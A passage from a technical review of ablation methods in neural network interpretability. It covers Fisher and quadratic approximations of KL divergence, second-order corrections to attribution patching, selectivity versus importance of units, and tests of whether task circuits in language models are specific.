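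The range of the logit changes limits how large these errors can be. Let $R$ be the gap between the largest and the smallest change in any logit. If one applies the changes gradually, their variance under the current probabilities can grow or shrink by a factor of at most $e^{Rt}$ by the time a fraction $t$ of the change is in place. Integrating along the way gives

$$\frac{2(e^{-R} + R - 1)}{R^2} \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\tfrac12 u^\top F u} \;\le\; \frac{2(e^{R} - R - 1)}{R^2}$$

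For $R = 0.4$, the exact divergence is between 0.88 and 1.15 times the approximation. For $R = 4$, it is between 0.38 and 6.2 times the approximation, which therefore gives little more than the order of magnitude. This bound assumes the logit changes are known, so estimating them with $Jd$ adds a further error.

The exact formula for KL divergence also shows what attribution patching misses when the measure is the loss. If the next token is $y$, the loss rises by

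$$\Big(\sum_i p_i u_i - u_y\Big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The part in brackets is linear in the logit changes. If the logits respond linearly to the edit, this part equals the attribution, so attribution patching understates the rise in loss by exactly the KL divergence. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 and an ablation lowers its logit by 4. The loss rises by 0.43 nats, but the attribution is 0.04, which is 0.39 too low. The gradient is small because a slight change in the logit would hardly affect such a confident prediction, whereas the ablation changes the logit a lot.

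### Accuracy in real models

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Dario Picozzi compared the quadratic prediction with the measured KL divergence for small changes to the activations of 11 models. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This confirms the derivation, but the changes were small by design.

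Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested a much wider range. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they moved activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted divergence stayed close to the observed one. However, random directions are a fairly easy test. They found that the directions of real concepts influence the output considerably more, so moving the same distance along one of them would change the logits more, and the approximation would lose accuracy at smaller strengths.

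Wang and colleagues rely on the quadratic form only where the second-order term dominates the higher-order ones. To produce a large change in behaviour, they take a series of steps and recompute the direction after each. They also show that the best steering direction stays accurate for larger changes than the predicted divergence does. Splitting an ablation into steps can't keep the approximation valid, because the goal is to measure the divergence between two fixed endpoints.

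The leading error in the quadratic prediction is cubic in the size of the edit. Picozzi splits it into two parts. One depends on how skewed the logit changes are under the original probabilities, which is why the direction of the change matters at $p = 0.99$ but not at $p = 0.5$. The other comes from the curvature of the layers between the edit and the output. In a test with four prompts on Pythia-410M, including this curvature reduced the mean error in the estimated cubic term from 0.345 to 0.018. The effect of an edit in an early layer can therefore depart from the quadratic prediction even if the logit changes are modest and evenly spread.

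The Fisher estimate doesn't always take less compute than the ablation it replaces. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to build $G$ for a model with 8 billion parameters, since the Jacobian alone would take thousands of passes at every step. Estimating the effect of a single ablation requires only $Jd$ and the variance of the result, not the whole matrix, but computing $Jd$ takes one pass through the later layers, which is about as much compute as running the ablation. The Fisher estimate saves compute when many features share the same passes. For example, a researcher can sample tokens from the model's own output, run one backward pass for the loss on each, and average the squared attributions. The same few passes then give an estimate of $d^\top G d$ for every feature, with some sampling noise.

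### Correcting attribution patching

For measures other than KL divergence, the second-order term is a correction to an estimate that is already useful. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation, then the effect of the ablation is

$$e = \nabla_h m \cdot d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d + \text{higher-order terms}$$

$H$ includes the curvature of both the later layers and the softmax, because the gradient of $m$ is not zero. Building $H$ in full would be impractical, but the correction requires only the product $Hd$. We can compute this product by taking the gradient as usual, forming the scalar $\nabla_h m \cdot d$, and differentiating it again with $d$ held fixed. On Pythia-410M, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

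Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the task with John and Mary they swapped the names, and for the other tasks they replaced one early token with a random one. They replaced each head's activation with its value from the altered prompt, and compared the estimated change in the log-probability of the right answer with the true change. Their main error measure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

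| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

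The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M. The two-token example shows how a correction can overshoot. If the correct token has a probability of 0.5 and its logit falls by 4, the attribution is 2.0 nats and the second-order term adds another 2.0, but the loss rises by only 3.3. The correction still halves the error in this case, but with a larger edit it can increase the error. The five-step version divides the edit into five equal parts and recalculates the gradient and the correction at the start of each. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

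The error on factual recall is harder to explain. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over points between the original activation and its replacement. This gives the exact effect with enough points, but with ten it still had an error of 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods should remove most of the error due to curvature, so much of the error on this task probably has another source.

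The correction also works for zero ablation. Zhang and Wang report that it reduced the median error across heads and prompts from 13.2% to 2.2% for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, from 19.2% to 4.1% for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, and from 9.4% to 4.7% for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task. The median error is lower than the error on the most important heads.

The error of attribution patching depends on where the edit is made. For MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when Zhang and Wang edited the input to the neuron's nonlinear function, and 4.3% when they edited that function's output. Some earlier methods correct for the curvature of this function alone, but that correction produced errors above 750%. The curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the model's output was 2 to 66 times as large as the function's own curvature, and the two were almost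 uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$).

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by that of the attribution and treat a high ratio as a sign that the attribution is unreliable. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off.

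A researcher who has flagged only a few heads might do better to ablate them than to calculate the correction. Calculating $Hd$ for one head takes longer than ablating it, so the correction saves time only when one calculation covers many heads. Zhang and Wang describe a way to do this by putting every component's edit into one vector $d$. Each head's share of the result then includes interactions between its edit and the others, which are absent when that head is ablated alone.

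### Averaging over inputs

The average KL divergence over a dataset is approximately the average of $\tfrac12 d^\top G d$, where both $d$ and $G$ vary with the input. For zero-ablation of a latent, $d = -fv$, and the prediction on each input is $\tfrac12 f^2 s$, where $s = v^\top G v$ is the sensitivity of the output to the latent's direction. It is tempting to average $G$ over the dataset first and then multiply by the latent's mean squared activation. As with the attributions earlier, this loses a covariance:

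$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[f^2 s] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[f^2]\, \mathbb{E}[s] + \tfrac12\, \mathrm{Cov}(f^2, s)$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 on 1% of tokens, and the sensitivity on those tokens is 0.01. Removing it causes a divergence of 0.08 nats where it fires and 0.0008 on average over all tokens. If the sensitivity on the other tokens is 0.001, the averaged matrix gives an estimate of about 0.00009, which is nine times too low. If it is 0.1, the estimate is about 0.008, which is ten times too high. These errors occur because nearly all of the average sensitivity comes from tokens where the latent is inactive, and the sensitivity on those tokens does not affect the ablation.

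The sensitivity of real models varies by context. Shafran and Geva measured how many directions in the residual stream account for most of the output's sensitivity at a given point in a text. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the available dimensions, and the set of directions changed from one context to another. Averaging $G$ over contexts therefore makes a direction that is crucial in a few contexts and irrelevant in the rest look mildly important in all of them.

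Averaging $G$ over inputs first is exact when the edit $d$ is the same vector on every input, because the average of $d^\top G d$ then equals $d^\top \mathbb{E}[G]\, d$. Steering often meets this condition. Picozzi averaged $G$ over four reference prompts and used the average to design edits that would disturb the model's continuations of those prompts as little as possible. Edits that followed the plain gradient disturbed those continuations 2.9 to 6.3 times as much for the same intended effect on the prompts used to design the edits. Zero-ablating a latent doesn't meet the condition, because the edit is proportional to an activation that varies with the input.

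### Squared activation as a shortcut

A simpler shortcut ignores the sensitivity and uses only a latent's mean squared activation, which requires no gradients. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) prove in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that, under certain assumptions, this quantity is proportional to the latent's influence. They wanted to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, without damaging its other abilities.

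They model the output as a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Its mean moves in a straight line as the latent's activation changes, by a vector $w_j$ for each unit of activation of latent $j$. Setting an activation of $f_j$ to zero moves the mean by $f_j w_j$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the average influence of the latent is

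$$\frac{\lVert w_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\; \mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$$

This has the same form as the Fisher approximation, with $\lVert w_j \rVert^2 / \sigma^2$ in place of the sensitivity $s$. It relies on $w_j$ and $\sigma$ being the same in every context. This assumption removes the covariance, but it conflicts with how a softmax output behaves, since the same change in the logits can have an effect 25 times as large in one context as in another.

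Even if the assumption holds, the result can't be used to rank different latents, because each has its own $w_j$. Suppose one latent has a mean squared activation of 16 and a sensitivity of 0.001, and another has a mean squared activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1. The first latent ranks higher by squared activation, but its influence is only 0.008 nats, compared with 0.05 nats for the second. The theorem does support comparing the same latent on two datasets, since the factor $\lVert w_j \rVert^2$ then cancels.

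Muhamed and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. They first keep the latents whose importance on the text to be forgotten is high relative to their importance on ordinary text, which the theorem supports. From these, they take the latents with the highest scores on the text to be forgotten, a step the theorem does not support. Their method reduced accuracy on questions about dangerous biology from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative, and kept 99.3% accuracy on general questions. But it also uses a classifier to decide when to intervene, and it pushes latents to large negative values instead of zero, so these results do not test whether squared activation is a good measure of ablation effects.

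### 303 latent ablations

Picozzi tested activation size and the Fisher prediction against actual ablations. The experiment used an SAE on layer 12 of Pythia-410M that keeps the 32 largest latents active on each token. Picozzi selected 71 latents using one set of 18 contexts and ablated them in a separate set of 18. Of these latents, 57 were active in the second set, which gave 303 combinations of latent and context. For each combination, Picozzi calculated $\tfrac12 d^\top G d$, then set the latent to zero and measured the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.

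The Fisher prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the activation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.069 to 0.136. Squaring doesn't change the order of the activation sizes, so squared activation on individual inputs has the same rank correlation of 0.896.

At least for this SAE, zeroing one latent was a small enough edit for the quadratic approximation to rank the ablations almost perfectly. Activation size ranked them better than its theoretical weakness might suggest, which means that differences in activation accounted for more of the ordering than differences in sensitivity. But the 303 ablations mix latents and contexts, and part of the 0.896 correlation for activation size may come from the same latent firing more strongly in some contexts than in others. The correlation therefore doesn't show how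 well activation size would rank the latents active on a single input. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model.

Picozzi used the same ablations to test attribution patching. For each comparison, Picozzi used the first set of contexts to choose output tokens and the direction in which their probabilities should move, and defined an objective from them. If $a$ is the gradient of that objective, the attribution is $a \cdot d$. Picozzi compared its absolute value with the ratio $(a \cdot d)^2 / d^\top G d$, which measures how much an ablation affects the chosen tokens relative to its effect on the whole output.

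| Outcome of the ablation | Rank correlation with attribution | Rank correlation with the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of the signed effect on the objective | 0.987 | 0.525 |
| Share of the total probability change that fell on the chosen tokens | 0.506 | 0.935 |
| Agreement with the expected directions of change | 0.354 | 0.746 |

Attribution patching ranked effects on the chosen tokens almost as well as the Fisher prediction ranked KL divergence. It was much worse at identifying ablations that affected only those tokens, since a latent with a large effect on them can have an even larger effect on everything else. The ratio can help identify such ablations, but it doesn't show how large their effects are, because doubling the latent's activation multiplies both $(a \cdot d)^2$ and $d^\top G d$ by four and leaves the ratio unchanged.

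## Effects on one class or task against effects on all

Picozzi's ratio compares an ablation's effect on a few chosen output tokens with its effect on the whole output. Researchers can also compare groups of inputs by measuring how much more an ablation damages one class or task than the others, which is the feature's specificity. Work on specificity began with image classifiers, where two studies published in 2018 seemed to disagree about whether units that respond mainly to one class are important.

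### Class selectivity and overall importance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether a unit that responds mainly to one class matters more than a unit that responds to many. A unit was a single neuron in fully connected networks and, in convolutional networks, all the outputs of one small pattern detector applied across the whole image.

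They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

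They then set each unit to zero and measured the change in loss over the whole test set. In a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Selective units were also no more important than others in a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated.

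Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be a misleading way to understand a network, and that such units might even harm performance. They limited the claim to class selectivity because they had not measured selectivity for simpler properties such as shapes or textures.

### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar ablations but recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene.

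One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

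These figures are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the mean of the class drops. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on just one of 365 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by half a point on every class would rank above it by average effect, as latent B ranked above latent A.

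When accuracy is measured on many classes, it is likely to drop on at least one of them by chance, even if the ablation has no systematic effect. Suppose an ablation corrects the model's answers on a random 2% of images and makes them wrong on another 2%. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the largest of the 365 class drops would typically be about 4 points. ImageNet has more classes and only 50 test images for each, so the largest drop there would be about 10 points. The drops for youth hostels and waterfalls are far too large to be noise, but a 10-point drop on ImageNet might be.

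Zhou and colleagues helped with this problem by comparing removing units with removing random directions. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the activations back. The largest class drops were smaller for random directions than for units. Both figures are maxima over the same classes, so chance alone can't account for the difference.

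They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later tested whether a few units were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained on Places. For each class, they ranked the units on training images, then used separate images to measure the effects of removing them. Class accuracy here is how often the network correctly tells one class from all the others on a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%.

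| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 eliminated about 89% of the network's advantage over chance on ski resorts, but only about 1% of its advantage over chance across all classes. Results were similar for other classes. Removing the top 20 units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

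### Do the two results conflict?

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding about overall accuracy. In AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit caused a smaller drop in overall accuracy but a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. The two papers agree on the effects of removing a selective unit, and differ mainly on whether an average over classes is the right measure of its importance.

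The number of classes explains only part of the original result, however. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so if removing a unit lowered accuracy by 50 points on one class alone, overall accuracy would fall by 5 points, which is easy to notice. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from a very small MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. Removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with by far the largest effect on the digit 1. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80. The first neuron was more selective and less important overall than the second, but its overall importance was still clear. A third ablation lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

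The CIFAR-10 network that Morcos and colleagues used had 64 to 512 units in each convolutional layer. In a network that size, removing a selective unit can have little effect even on the class it responds to most, because other units may supply the same information. Morcos and colleagues didn't report the effects by class, so their results don't show how often this happened.

Networks can learn to classify well without selective units. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty or reward for selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2% for one network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried. However, a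 network that has already learned to use a bed detector may still depend on it to recognise bedrooms.

### Selectivity within and across layers

The relation between selectivity and importance can also change when researchers compare units from different layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger examined this in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), using fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, as a binary variable $T$, and compared $T$ with the class $Y$.

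For each class $y$, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T)$ measures how unusual the neuron's behaviour is on that class. Mutual information averages these divergences over the classes, and their maximum is what Amjad and colleagues call KL selectivity:

$$I(T;Y) = \sum_y P(y)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T), \qquad S_{\mathrm{KL}} = \max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T)$$

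The two measures can rank neurons differently. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and each neuron is active on every image of certain classes and on no other images.

| Classes on which the neuron is active | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.33 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 5 of 10 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |

The first neuron identifies one class perfectly but gives little information about the other nine, while the second halves the number of possible classes for every image. Both measures are observational. To test them against ablation, Amjad and colleagues set neurons to zero in the order ranked by each measure and compared the rise in classification error with the rise from removing neurons in a random order. They removed many neurons because removing only one often had a negligible effect.

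When all the neurons in the MNIST network were ranked together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random. This effect was much stronger in networks trained with dropout. Within a single layer, however, removing the neurons with the most mutual information or the highest KL selectivity usually did the most harm.

Differences between layers explain the reversal. Neurons in later layers tend to carry more information about the class than those in the first layer, but many of them are redundant. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output. Ablating neurons across the whole network from lowest to highest mutual information therefore damages the network badly, because it removes the first layer early. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are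 combined.

Amjad and colleagues use the paradox to reconcile their results with the earlier ones, but it can't fully explain the difference. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer, and found that it was negative mainly in early layers and absent in later ones. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, may account for some of the remaining difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between their measures and importance in networks trained with it.

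KL selectivity can also mislead when one class is especially easy to recognise, because that class may supply the maximum for every neuron in a layer. The ranking then reflects only how well each neuron detects that class, and keeping only the top-ranked neurons might leave a network that can't tell the other classes apart.

### Circuits for six language tasks

In language models, tasks usually take the place of classes. Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits that researchers find for a task are specific to it. They used six tasks:

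- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- easy science questions from a benchmark called ARC
- harder science questions from the same benchmark

The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. They had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

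Li and Subramani estimated the importance of every component on each of 1,000 prompts per task. A component entered the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

They defined reuse as the average share of a prompt's own top components that belong to the task's circuit. High reuse means that the model relies on much the same components on every prompt. To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

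$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. A gap of zero means ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

Li and Subramani used two attribution methods. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, with five points between the original prompt and an altered one. RelP uses a single backward pass with modified rules for passing importance back through each layer. The table gives the median reuse across models and tasks, and the average gap in percentage points.

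| Circuit made of | Attribution method | Reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were similar across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits were task-specific, though they included only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt. The choice of value used to replace ablated activations had little effect on this contrast.

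In the Gemma models, the gap for heads and MLP blocks is near zero because the circuits found with EAP-IG consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and ablating nearly every MLP block would damage almost any task. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 24 of the model's 26 blocks, and the circuits for logic and indirect objects were identical. Specific computations could still exist inside the blocks, and the neuron results suggest that they do.

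Whole components also showed some specificity when Li and Subramani divided the circuits into shared and unshared parts. For most tasks, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the components unique to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task. For addition, however, ablating the components unique to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

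### Size-matched controls

Removing a large part of a model will do some damage whichever part it is. Li and Subramani therefore also ablated a random set of components from outside each circuit, designed to match it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a circuit's necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

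A positive value means the circuit matters more than a random set of the same size. For neuron circuits, the average was 0.49 with EAP-IG and 0.50 with RelP. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, it was 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP.

The 0.56 is hard to interpret because many of these circuits can't be properly matched with a random set of components from outside the circuit. A circuit with 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two for the random set, and the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of that model's blocks, leaving none. The random set must then contain more heads or fewer components in total, and either could make ablating it less damaging than ablating a proper match. Neuron circuits don't have this problem because each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from.

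A size-matched control can show that a circuit matters to a task, but not that the circuit is specific to that task. Removing a set of components that every task needs would do far more damage than removing a random set of the same size, but the specificity gap would still be zero. The specificity gap, however, does not correct for size. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for the colour questions contained about 6,900 neurons, while the other five circuits averaged about 1,200. Part of the gap for the colour questions may therefore be due to the larger number of neurons removed.

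The harder science questions are better evidence because their circuit had only about 170 neurons, compared with an average of about 2,600 for the other five circuits. Ablating it still removed more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions, while ablating the others removed less than a third on average.

### Fragile tasks and damaging circuits

When an ablation greatly lowers accuracy on one task and barely affects another, the first task may simply be easier to disrupt. For example, a long calculation can fail if any step goes wrong, whereas a model may have several ways to recognise a familiar phrase. Ablating only one circuit can't show whether that circuit is specific to the first task or the task is just easier to disrupt.

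The table gives three hypothetical results for an arithmetic circuit and a reading circuit. Each cell lists the drop in accuracy on arithmetic, then the drop on reading.

| Explanation | Ablate the arithmetic circuit | Ablate the reading circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic is fragile | 40, 5 | 40, 5 |
| The arithmetic circuit is important to everything | 40, 40 | 5, 5 |
| Both circuits are specific | 40, 5 | 5, 40 |

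A researcher who ablated only the arithmetic circuit would get the same result in the first and third rows, and one who measured only arithmetic accuracy could not distinguish the second row from the third. The specificity gap compares different circuits on the same task, so it accounts for the task's fragility but not for some circuits doing more damage in general. The studies of single classes mostly compare different classes after the same ablation, so they account for how much damage the ablation does in general but not for some classes being more fragile.

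Adding the two circuits' drops on their own tasks and subtracting their drops on each other's tasks corrects for both fragility and general damage. The result is 0 in the first two rows and 70 in the third. This works when the two effects are additive, but accuracy has limits that can hide a difference. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents, Gemma 2 2B answered only 51% of the logic questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so no ablation could have shown that a circuit was specific to logic.

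*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating some circuits damaged more tasks than ablating others. Ablating groups of SAE latents found for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tasks at or near 100%. Ablating those found for changing the form of verbs lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to 62–73%. Both experiments used the same tasks, so the difference can't be due to some tasks being easier to disrupt.

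*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* applied a cross-task design to six models (24 to 123 billion parameters), using 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, the researchers used counterfactual ablation on the 0.1% of neurons with the largest attributions, then tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks. They ablated the same number of neurons for every task, so differences in circuit size can't explain the results.

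| Domain whose neurons were removed | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Performance on each domain's tasks also fell more when that domain's own neurons were removed than when other domains' neurons were, which rules out fragility as the main explanation. The test was also demanding because the neurons came from one task and the damage was measured on a different one. The results suggest that neuron circuits are also specific in models much larger than those of Li and Subramani.

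### How circuits and groups depend on the researcher

A test of specificity also depends on how the researcher finds the circuit. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, whose component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did. Neuron circuits were specific under both methods, so that conclusion is better supported than a claim about which neurons belong to a circuit.

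People define the classes and tasks, and these may not match the divisions in a network's computation. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched recognisable concepts were important to many classes. A snow detector helps with ski resorts, but it would probably look more specific if someone grouped the images by whether they contained snow. Likewise, Li and Subramani count easy and hard science questions as separate tasks, although the neuron circuits for these two tasks overlap far more than those for any other pair. If both tasks use the same neurons, including each in the other's comparison tasks shrinks the measured gap between the effect on the chosen task and the effect on other tasks.

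*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* takes its four domains from research on the human brain and describes its assignment of tasks to those domains as hypotheses. Grouping the tasks only by the overlap between their neurons largely recovered the same four domains. This makes the division less arbitrary, but the analysis could only find groups among the 46 tasks in the study. In any such study, neurons that appear specific to one task may also be essential to something the study did not test.

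Even within a well-chosen task, different prompts can depend on different features. In the experiment with SAE latents, Li and Subramani found 256 latents that were among the most important on at least half of the prompts for indirect object identification. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated each prompt's own top 10% of latents, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

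## How the token chosen changes a latent's measured effect

A latent's effect varies between the tokens where it fires, so a researcher who ablates it at one token has to choose which one. Researchers often choose the token where the latent's activation is highest in the sampled text.

### The hardest-firing token

Noël traces this convention to neuroscience, where researchers often characterise a neuron by the stimulus that excites it most. This is a sensible way to find out what a latent responds to, but a latent's effect at the token that activates it most is not an estimate of its average effect or its mean effect when active.

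Suppose a latent fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on one of them and 2 on the other 99. If the output is equally sensitive to the latent on every token, the KL divergence from removing it grows roughly with the square of the activation. It might be 0.5 nats on the token where the activation is 10 and 0.02 nats on each of the other 99.

| What the researcher measures | Result |
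|---|---|
| Effect at the hardest-firing token | 0.5 nats |
| Mean effect when active | 0.025 nats |
| Average effect over all tokens | 0.00025 nats |

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* shows that in real text the sensitivity varies too, sometimes together with the activation. Measuring at the token with the highest activation can therefore give a figure that is too low as well as too high. Using more text makes averages more stable, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the larger sample may contain a token with a higher activation, which then becomes the one measured.

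Ablating a latent at one location leaves its other activations on the same input intact. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in an image classifier, removing a latent only at the location where it activated most strongly had almost no effect on the output. Removing it across the whole image had a larger effect but never changed the predicted class.

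The token on which a latent activates most strongly also depends on the SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same model can assign different activations to similar latents, so a researcher comparing those latents may measure their effects at different tokens.

### Six SAEs from one starting point

Noël tested how much this matters by training six SAEs for each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, on activations from layer 12 of 26. Earlier research had found that SAEs with different random starting weights share only about 30% of their latents. Noël therefore started each model's six SAEs from the same weights, so that latents with the same number could be compared.

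One SAE was the baseline, and each of the others differed from it in one training choice. One was trained with a tenth of the learning rate, one with half as many active latents per token, and one on the same text in a different order. In the other two, Noël limited how far the latents' directions could move from their starting points.

Noël subtracted each latent's contribution at a single token and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions there, repeating this at up to six of the latent's strongest tokens. The main results come from 384 sequences of 512 tokens.

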